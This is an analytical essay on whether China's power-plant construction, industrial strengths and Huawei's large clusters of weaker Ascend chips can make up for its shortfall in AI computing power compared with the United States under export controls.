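# Can China's strengths in energy, manufacturing, robotics and talent make up for having less AI computing power?

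## The compute gap and the claim that other strengths can make up for it

The United States and its allies design and make nearly all of the advanced chips that run modern AI. China has far fewer of these chips, and since 2022 American rules have aimed to maintain that gap. But China builds power plants and factories on a larger scale than the United States, installs more robots, trains more engineers, and has a government that can direct money and companies toward a plan. Some analysts and executives think these strengths will let China turn AI into economic and strategic power faster than its shortage of chips would suggest. Others think these strengths can't make up for the shortage, because every use of AI requires chips.

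### Compute and the controls on it

"Compute" is short for computing power. In AI it comes mostly from chips specialised for doing enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running constantly, and AI companies link thousands of them in data centres, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts often count in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

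AI companies need compute for training and inference. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and researchers also use a good deal of compute for experiments to find better methods. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a piece of work. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but every user and every task adds to the total, so a country that wants AI in all its offices and factories needs a large stock of chips long after training ends.

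A few companies dominate the supply chain for these chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the processor, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, US and allied export controls have broadly restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China, and they also cover chipmaking machines and memory. The US tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year.

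Until 19 November 2026, US rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese firms could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a rule in force since that date requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press reports that the rule applies in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China. Beijing has also been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so some of the shortage is China's own choice, made in the hope that accepting it now will build a domestic industry.

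### How far behind China is

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. In *Why America Wins*, the group expected those shares to hold through 2027. The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is lower for China. Its October 2026 figures show that 72% of the AI compute that has come into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

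The two estimates use different methods, so the drop from 15% to 10% is weak evidence of a trend, but ownership figures also point to a decline. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute, were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither share includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so both understate what those firms could use before November.

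Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%.

Chinese models trail by much less than one might expect from these ratios. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, they have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier (the most capable models at a given time) since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model released six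 months earlier.

Some estimates are lower. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap has shrunk to about 3%, and the view of Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, that China is two to three months behind. A percentage gap is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the tests are. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 41.7% against 78% on a private CAISI test of converting software from one programming language to another. Months are the better unit, and three to eight months is a fair reading of the current evidence.

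Anthropic's *2028* (2026) credits Chinese talent and two workarounds for keeping the lag short despite the wide chip gap. The workarounds are smuggling or renting American chips, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability cheaply. Anthropic, an American AI developer, is an interested party because it sells models that others distil, but events this autumn fit its account. Z.ai, the maker of GLM, has missed its November date for its next flagship, partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation, according to sources of The Business Times. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that a complete end to distillation could stretch the lag to nine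 months, according to Parekh, who draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. These are anonymous accounts of plans and fears, and the new rule is only weeks old.

### From a trained model to factory output

To gain any kind of power from AI, a country has to train a good model, run it at scale for millions of users and tasks, get firms and government offices to use it, and, where the output is physical, produce goods with its help. Training and running models depend mainly on chips. Chips matter less directly to whether a hospital changes its routines or a factory line speeds up, and much of the hope for China lies in these later steps.

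Arguments for China's chances tend to run three claims together, though each needs its own kind of evidence.

The more-compute claim is that one of China's other strengths will give it more working chips or let it get more computing out of its total stock. People usually cite China's lead in adding power capacity, which OpenAI calls the "electron gap", to argue that China has enough spare electricity to run less efficient chips. The test of this claim is how much compute is installed and running, so new power plants count only if there are chips for them to power.

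The worth-more claim is that China, despite its smaller stock of compute, will get more out of each unit, for example through better algorithms or wider use in industry. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has 72% of the compute and China has 10%, so China would have to get about seven times as much benefit from each unit to match the American total. It may not need to match that total, because plenty of useful factory software runs on modest hardware.

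One version of the claim is that China is behind in compute and will stay behind for some years, but that its industrial capacity will eventually make up for it. Whether this is right depends on when AI progress is fastest. Even the AI Futures Project, which firmly believes compute matters more than industrial capacity, accepts a version of this argument. It thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly, and that China will be in a strong position if the fastest AI progress doesn't come until that decade.

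| Strength | Where it acts | How it would stand in for chips | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Training and running models | Powers more chips, including inefficient ones | More compute |
| Manufacturing | Producing goods | Turns AI designs and plans into products at scale | Worth more; pays later |
| Robots | Producing goods | Let AI models do physical work | Worth more; pays later |
| Talent | Training | Finds algorithms that need fewer chips | Worth more |
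| State direction | Training; use in firms and the state | Pools scattered chips; pushes adoption | More compute for one project; worth more |

State direction differs from the other entries in the table because pooling chips doesn't increase the national total, though it can give one project a larger share. The AI Futures Project imagined China holding 15% of the world's compute and putting two-thirds of its chips into a single national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. With a 10% national share, the same degree of pooling would give the project less than 7%.

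China has also put state money into chipmaking itself. Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the export controls began, as Anthropic points out, but Chinese chipmakers are still well behind.

### The two positions

The most famous statement of the case for China came from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race" because of its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. Within hours he had softened this to China being "nanoseconds behind", and his remark should be discounted somewhat because he had chips to sell there. In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that on current trends China will far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, because it is adding so much electricity. Its share of AI chips so far points the other way. Others put more weight on how AI is used. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than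 any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes an American industry making moonshot attempts at general intelligence and a Chinese one more concerned with practical applications, with dozens of companies producing competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery firm Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. On this view, a country whose models are half a year behind can still gain more from them if it gets them into use faster. Revenue does not show this advantage yet. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

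Anthropic made the opposing case on 14 May 2026. It accepted that China has excellent researchers, cheap and abundant energy and plenty of data, but argued that none of these helps a developer who has too little compute. In its view, better algorithms can't make up for the shortage either, because developers need chips to run the experiments that find them. Anthropic also expects the lead to grow as AI models do more of the research that produces the next models. A company with more compute would then get better algorithms too, so the gap in ability would widen even if the gap in chips did not.

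From this, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped smuggling, closed off overseas data centres and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with the lead growing. In the other, it has done none of this, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese firms and ministries have adopted them quickly, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. Washington and the American labs have since started doing most of what Anthropic asked for, so the next year or so will be a fair test of its forecast. The nine months that DeepSeek's researchers feared would be a real setback for China, but less than the 12 months at the low end of Anthropic's range.

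The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic ranks model ability first among four fronts of the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, yet it says China could overcome having weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad. The camps differ over how large the gap in ability will become. A country can make up for a six-month lag with quick adoption, but if models two years ahead can do whole categories of work that older ones cannot, quick adoption of the older ones may not help much.

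### Two questions to ask of any strength

A strength does most to make up for the compute gap when it eases the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output. More of anything else adds little. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits Huawei's production in 2026, so another power station or a better assembly line would hardly raise it. The constraint can also change over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Together, these two advantages leave Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's, and Huawei's weaker chips will by then account for a large part of the gap. The constraint can also differ between rivals. Electricity may add little in a country that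 is short of chips, but it could still matter a great deal if American companies have chips they cannot power.

How long an advantage lasts also depends on whether the other side can buy or copy it. Chips are hard to copy, as China's long effort shows, but easy to use once bought. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A single change in trade policy could therefore have undone years of American advantage. Likewise, if American companies can order the turbines, hire the engineers or import the robots, China's lead in them lasts only until they arrive.

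## China's power-plant construction and the "electron gap"

Jensen Huang and Elon Musk both pointed to electricity when they predicted that China would come out ahead in AI. China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2025, according to *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Energy Connects. One gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city. Since 2021 China has added more capacity than the United States has in its whole history. Chinese plants generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the American total, according to Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026).

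Solar and wind made up four-fifths of the new capacity. Official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) show that solar contributed 315 GW and wind 119 GW, both records. Most of the rest burns coal. Thermal capacity grew 6% to just over 1,500 GW, an increase of around 90 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). Hydropower, nuclear and other plants account for the last 20 GW or so. The United States also builds more solar than anything else, but it added only 43 GW in 2025, according to *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025* from SEIA, the American solar industry's trade body.

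### OpenAI's submission and the forecasts to 2030

The phrase "electron gap" comes from OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). It compared the 429 GW of power capacity China added in 2024 with the 1,251 GW installed in the entire United States. China had built the equivalent of a third of the American system in one year. A month later, Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the White House science office that the US had added only 51 GW in 2024. Lehane (2025) asked for a national target of 100 GW a year, supported by tax credits for transformer makers, government loans, faster permits and a strategic reserve of materials such as copper.

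OpenAI had planned almost 7 GW of data centres, so it would gain from nearly everything on that list. But the Chinese figure does not depend on OpenAI, because an analyst at Climate Energy Finance gave the Delaware Valley Journal the same number, 429 GW. The Journal used a lower American count, so its ratio was ten to one instead of eight to one.

China's lead will grow, though estimates of how fast vary a lot. Under its 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), China aims to add about 1,500 GW of capacity, two-thirds of it renewable. That is about 300 GW a year, well below what it added in 2025. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, forecasts that China will add more than 3,400 GW over five years, or more than 680 GW a year, almost six times what it expects the United States to add.

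The two numbers differ mainly because the plan sets a target, while BloombergNEF forecasts what developers will build. Officials have good reason to choose a target they are sure to meet. Counting rules may explain some of the remaining difference, because a solar farm's panels usually have a higher rating than the equipment that connects them to the grid, and forecasters don't all use the same rating. China's power industry association expects more than 400 GW of new generating capacity in 2026, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. That would be less than in 2025 but still well above the plan's yearly average.

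### From installed capacity to delivered electricity

Installed capacity is the most power that a country's plants could produce at one moment. The electricity they deliver over a year also depends on their capacity factor, the average share of maximum output that they produce. A nuclear reactor that stops only for refuelling and repairs can exceed 90%. A solar farm produces nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so it delivers far less electricity from the same capacity. A country that builds mostly solar will therefore have a bigger lead in capacity than in electricity generated.

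Wind and solar farms made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied 22% of the year's output, according to China's State Council. They generated 2.3 trillion kilowatt-hours, an average of 266 GW over the year. Their capacity rose from about 1,400 GW to 1,840 GW during the year, and dividing 266 GW by the midpoint gives a capacity factor of about 16%. The same calculation for all other Chinese plants gives about 47%. Multiplying the capacity added in 2025 by these factors gives an estimate of what it could deliver over a full year.

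| Added in China in 2025 | Capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 434 | 16% | 70 |
| Coal, gas, hydropower, nuclear and other | 109 | 47% | 51 |
| Total | 543 | 22% | about 120 |

So the 543 GW would deliver about 120 GW on average, which is still four times what all the world's AI data centres could draw. Epoch AI estimates that they could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. The data centres would draw 30 GW only if all the chips ran at full power at once, so their actual consumption is lower.

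The comparison also overstates China's advantage in other ways. Solar farms produce no power at night, when data centres still need it. Most of the new electricity also goes to other users. Chinese consumption grew 5% in 2025 to 10,368 billion kilowatt-hours, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and that growth alone took up an average of about 56 GW. After subtracting that growth, a single year's construction still leaves about twice as much power as the world's AI data centres could use.

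American power plants generate more electricity relative to their capacity than Chinese plants do. EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, puts wind and solar output at 760 billion kilowatt-hours. At 17% of the total, that implies about 4.5 trillion kilowatt-hours for the whole country, or 510 GW on average. This is about 41% of American capacity, compared with 33% in China. China therefore has three times the capacity of the United States but generates 2.4 times as much electricity, which is still a substantial lead.

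### How China builds ahead of demand

Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern, run nearly all of China's grid. They build to national plans with cheap loans from state banks, so they can build a line before it has customers. An American utility usually has to persuade a regulator that its customers need a line before it can charge them for it.

Much of China's solar, wind and hydropower is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. The grid companies carry it to the cities on ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800,000 volts or more to reduce the power lost on the way. The industry association expects spending on these lines to keep rising.

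All this leaves China with a lot of spare power capacity. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there considered power a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware, citing the Fortune article, puts China's reserve at 80% to 100%. David Fishman of the Lantau Group, a consultancy, told Bloomberg that grid connection is "a non-issue in China" for new data centres. Goldman Sachs analysts expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the power demand of all the world's data centres.

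These reserve figures need some care because they include solar panels, which are no help on a winter evening. The industry association expected supplies in some regions to be tight in the summer of 2026. Coal makes the slack dependable. China's thermal plants alone could produce more than 1,500 GW, while the country consumes about 1,180 GW on average. China increasingly keeps these plants in reserve. Thermal capacity grew 6% in 2025, yet thermal output in December was 3.2% lower than a year earlier, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics. A private owner would hesitate to build plants that will often stand idle, but the Chinese state accepts the cost, and data centre developers get a connection without much of a wait.

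### What slows the United States

American power companies have had little practice at expanding. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades. Equipment makers, regulators and grid operators had all adjusted to a system that hardly changed. Yet Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* attributes the delay to connecting new data centres, and the plants that would power them, to the grid, rather than to a general shortage of energy. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Applicants wait in a queue that doesn't prioritise the most important projects. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. *The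 Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) reports that in the region run by PJM, the grid operator that serves northern Virginia's data centres, the time from application to operation has grown from under two years in 2008 to more than eight in 2025.

A place in the queue doesn't help much without a transmission line to connect to. The International Energy Agency estimates that building one takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and Lehane mentions in his letter that a line in the Midwest, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, took 13.

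Equipment is also scarce. Before the AI boom, buyers waited two to two and a half years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power lines and users. They now wait four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Many of the transformers come from China. The wait for large gas turbines is five to seven years. Developers turned to small turbines instead, but by the end of 2025 those were nearly sold out until 2028, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's *Year-end update on "Braggawatt" powered AI Data Centers*.

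The newsletter writer rokosbas reports in *The Real AI Bottleneck* that local opposition, largely over rising electricity prices, has blocked or delayed more than $60 billion of planned data centres.

For these reasons, some analysts think electricity, not chips, is the binding constraint on American AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this as its premise. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg much the same, and Morgan Stanley forecasts a power shortfall of 47 GW by 2028, even counting the gas turbines data centres install for themselves. Musk predicted in January 2026 that companies outside China would soon, perhaps within the year, make more chips than they could switch on.

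### The reply from Epoch AI

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. Their colleague Ostrovsky makes a similar case in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), concluding that the US will "probably" keep up with demand from data centres. Ostrovsky says American electricity output stayed flat for so long because demand was flat and inflation-adjusted prices hardly moved, so nobody had a reason to build more capacity.

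The argument rests on how little electricity costs compared with the chips that use it. For example, a chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1,000 watts needs 2.5 kilowatts with Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other equipment. Running it all year takes 21,900 kilowatt-hours, which at 10 cents each costs about $2,200, or 7% of the chip's price. Halving the electricity price would save $1,100 a year, less than 4% of the chip's price.

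Now suppose the chip has a useful life of five years. It loses $6,000 of its value each year, whether it runs or not. A company with chips in a warehouse would do better to pay triple the normal tariff for a year, an extra $4,400 per chip, than to wait a year for a cheap connection. Waiting would also mean missing the revenue the chips could earn.

Cheap power does little for a Chinese company that is short of chips. By the same calculation, paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would save it about $5,500 per chip over five years. The savings on six chips would roughly pay for one more, if export controls let the company buy it. Cheap power saves more money on Huawei's clusters, which use a lot of electricity for the computing they do, but even there it only lowers the cost of running chips that China already has.

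Willingness to pay for power helps only if power is available. The quickest option is to generate it from gas at the data centre, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. It also hastily installed gas turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby spiked. Such haste can provoke the kind of opposition that delays other projects. Solar farms with batteries are another option, but current batteries run down after a few hours, too soon to cover a long night or a cloudy week.

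Flexible demand could free up the most power. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, such as on very hot afternoons, and much of that capacity sits unused the rest of the time. Ostrovsky says the existing grid could spare 76 GW for data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% during these peaks, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours. US AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 on current trends.

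As Ostrovsky admits, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run spread over many thousands of chips is awkward to interrupt, and customers dislike slow answers. But in its letter, OpenAI says its own data centres can cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, and asks regulators to connect such customers sooner. This is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the letter, because if flexible data centres can use the slack in the existing grid, the US needs fewer new power plants than a target of 100 GW a year suggests.

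### What has happened in 2026

Nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity that developers had planned for 2026 has been delayed or cancelled, according to NYU DRI. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centre connections because its grid could not carry them. PJM holds capacity auctions to pay plant owners in advance to be available. Its latest auction reached the price cap and still left PJM 6 GW below its reliability target, the first time this had happened. As of April, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW in operation, out of more than 9 GW that Epoch AI projects for 2029.

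Other evidence suggests that the build-out is going ahead anyway. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, projected in June that US data centres would add 21 GW in 2026, and thought that headlines about delays were often exaggerated. Its projection is hard to reconcile with NYU DRI's figures, which imply that only about 6 GW is on schedule.

Chip sales offer a rough check. If the United States gets its usual 72% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year, it will need more than 10 GW to run them, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If only 6 GW had opened, well over a million Nvidia chips would be sitting unused. Some probably are, since Ma reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has complained of being short of power, not chips. But companies would be unlikely to keep ordering at this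 rate if they could power only half of what they bought, so the SemiAnalysis figure looks more accurate.

On-site power has grown from an experiment into standard practice. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) described the turn to gas a year ago. By September 2026 SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of firm orders for generating equipment at AI data centres, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter. Only about 3 GW of computing capacity will be running on such equipment by the end of the year. Orders on this scale support Epoch AI's view that AI companies will pay what it takes, but they don't yet show that suppliers can deliver on time. SemiAnalysis also warns of substantial risk in getting from an order to a working site.

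Electricity prices have moved against Epoch AI's optimism more than any other evidence has. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers instead blame flawed forecasts by the grid operator, and point to Texas, which also has many data centres but had a much smaller increase. Up to 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average.

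Even a 76% increase in the whole electricity tariff would add only about $1,700 a year to an AI company's cost of running the chip in the example. Households feel price increases much more, and they vote for the local officials who approve or block data centres. High electricity prices are therefore more likely to hold back American AI through politics than through the companies' budgets.

### What the electron gap does for China

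China's AI industry needs very little of the new power. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so its share of the 30 GW is perhaps 3 GW, or a few GW more because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. A country that adds 543 GW in a year has enough power for that, and building more plants won't give it more computing until it has more chips.

The gap could still help China by slowing the United States, but the slowdown would have to be severe. Even if a power shortage stopped all growth in American compute tomorrow and China's compute doubled every year, China would need almost three years to catch up, because it has only a seventh of the American total. The actual American delays are much milder, and Chinese compute can't double every year unless its chip supply does.

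The 2030s could be different. Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy in the British government, starts *AI is going to run out of power* from a projection that American AI data centres will grow tenfold, from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. Another tenfold rise would take them to 500 GW in 2035. More recent counts put the 2025 figure well above 5 GW, so the dates are approximate, but 500 GW is about as much as all American power plants now deliver on average. On-site gas turbines and a few hours of flexibility would not cover that. China could supply it with a little over four years of construction at the 2025 rate, if nothing else needed the power. Its chipmakers would also have to be producing AI chips in large numbers by then, which the AI Futures Project thinks is possible.

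## Huawei's clusters and the western data centres: turning electricity into computing

Some Chinese analysts think cheap electricity can make up for weak chips. Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, argues in Zheng's *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (2026) that China's ability to add cheap power quickly may offer a way around the American chip controls. Chinese factories can't make chips as efficient as Nvidia's, but a company with plenty of electricity can run more of the less efficient ones. This is more or less Huawei's official strategy. In September 2025 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company would meet China's long-term demand by building very large systems with the chipmaking processes available in mainland China, according to Huawei.

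### How 384 weaker chips outrun 72 better ones

The CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Its closest American rival at the time was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. An Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but the Huawei system has more than five times as many chips. The table uses SemiAnalysis's figures, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second, and a teraFLOPS is a thousandth of that.

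| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Computing speed (petaFLOPS) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Power draw (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Power per teraFLOPS (watts) | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

Nvidia racks with the same total speed as one CloudMatrix would draw about 242 kilowatts. Huawei's system uses 317 kilowatts more, or an extra 2.8 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant running. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, SemiAnalysis's own article (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), reports that Huawei's system uses 2.5 times the power for each calculation, slightly more than the 2.3 times implied by these figures.

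Adding up the speeds of a cluster's chips is a fair measure of its power only if the chips can work together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. A chip waiting for data does no useful work. Nvidia keeps its 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper cables, which use little power but only work over short distances. Huawei's chips fill 12 racks and its switches fill four more, so it needs optical cables to cover the longer distances. Thousands of small devices called transceivers turn the electrical signals into light and back. Every Ascend chip can send data to any other at up to 400 gigabytes per second, a little under half the speed of Nvidia's links.

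Transceivers use power and break down. In 2022 Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links, then dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it couldn't get better chips and wasn't short of electricity. SemiAnalysis described China as having no power constraints, "just silicon constraints".

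The design suits some kinds of work very well, including running models made of hundreds of smaller networks, called experts. Many recent models are built this way and use only a few experts for each token (a word or word fragment). Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, spread DeepSeek-R1 over the system so that each piece of silicon held a single expert. Each Ascend chip then produced 1,943 tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. Relative to the chips' rated speeds, this was higher than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

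Most of the team works for Huawei, and the comparison was with an older generation of Nvidia chips. It also measured output per unit of rated speed rather than per watt, so it doesn't show that the electricity penalty is any smaller. When the team required faster replies, with under 15 milliseconds between tokens, output fell to 538 tokens per second. Still, the results are good evidence that the links work and that the system can serve a large model efficiently.

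Results for training are worse. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although its rated speed is almost 80% of the H100's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to CANN, Huawei's programming software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's.

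### The successors and the Sugon 8000

By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. If each has 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000 chips and draw about 560 megawatts.

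The next model, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was supposed to link 8,192 chips. The one Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024, according to Jiemian's *From chips to systems* (2026). The full design consists of eight blocks of 1,024 chips, so the exhibit was probably one block. With 8,192 chips, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip, so data moving between distant chips has to share links, and software has to keep most traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

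The new system also needs about five chips to match one Blackwell, up from about three with the 910C. Huawei rates the 1,024-chip version at 1,000 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that many models now use. Three GB200 racks, with 216 Blackwell chips in total, would slightly exceed that. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the chip because smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that it depends on Chinese factories.

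Huawei has also shrunk its plans for the following generation. In 2025 it announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Ascend 960 supernode it presented in September 2026 has 4,096. Each chip should roughly match an H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei says the system's new optical parts will save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip, so it evidently thinks power is worth saving even in China.

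The Ascend 950 systems are now in commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that customers in China could rent them from 30 September and customers abroad from 30 November. Huawei says they can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. This reliability would remove one of the main objections to machines with so many parts, but so far the only evidence for it is Huawei's own claim.

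Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, has built the largest cluster of domestic chips. Its site in Zhengzhou, in central China, had 60,000 processors in April, according to Ma Si's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). By the summer it had grown into the 100,000-processor Sugon 8000. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, describes a visit for the state newspaper Global Times. The machines fill a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. A liquid bath cools them, so nearly all the electricity goes into computing. If used only for inference, the cluster could reportedly meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens.

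If that estimate is right, China would need between one and two million such processors to meet all its current demand. But 100,000 Sugon cards may be much slower than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the state media reports focus on the number of cards. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute* warns against ranking the systems by size, because some vendors count the cards in a rack and others count the cards in a whole cluster. Mengying Tao of Sinolytics calls supernodes "a workaround, not a cure". Only a few Chinese vendors have deployed them commercially at scale, and many of the machines on show in Shanghai were prototypes.

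### Chips run out before power does

A CloudMatrix compensates for the poor quality of Chinese chips by using more of them, but China is short of chips. Factories cut chips from silicon discs called wafers. The AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's system needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of an Nvidia system with the same performance. The group expects the ratio to get worse as Huawei switches to Chinese wafers and memory.

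The first CloudMatrix systems relied heavily on foreign parts. Huawei got about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, and stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US banned their sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production still depends on foreign memory, and expects the company to use up the rest of the stockpile this year.

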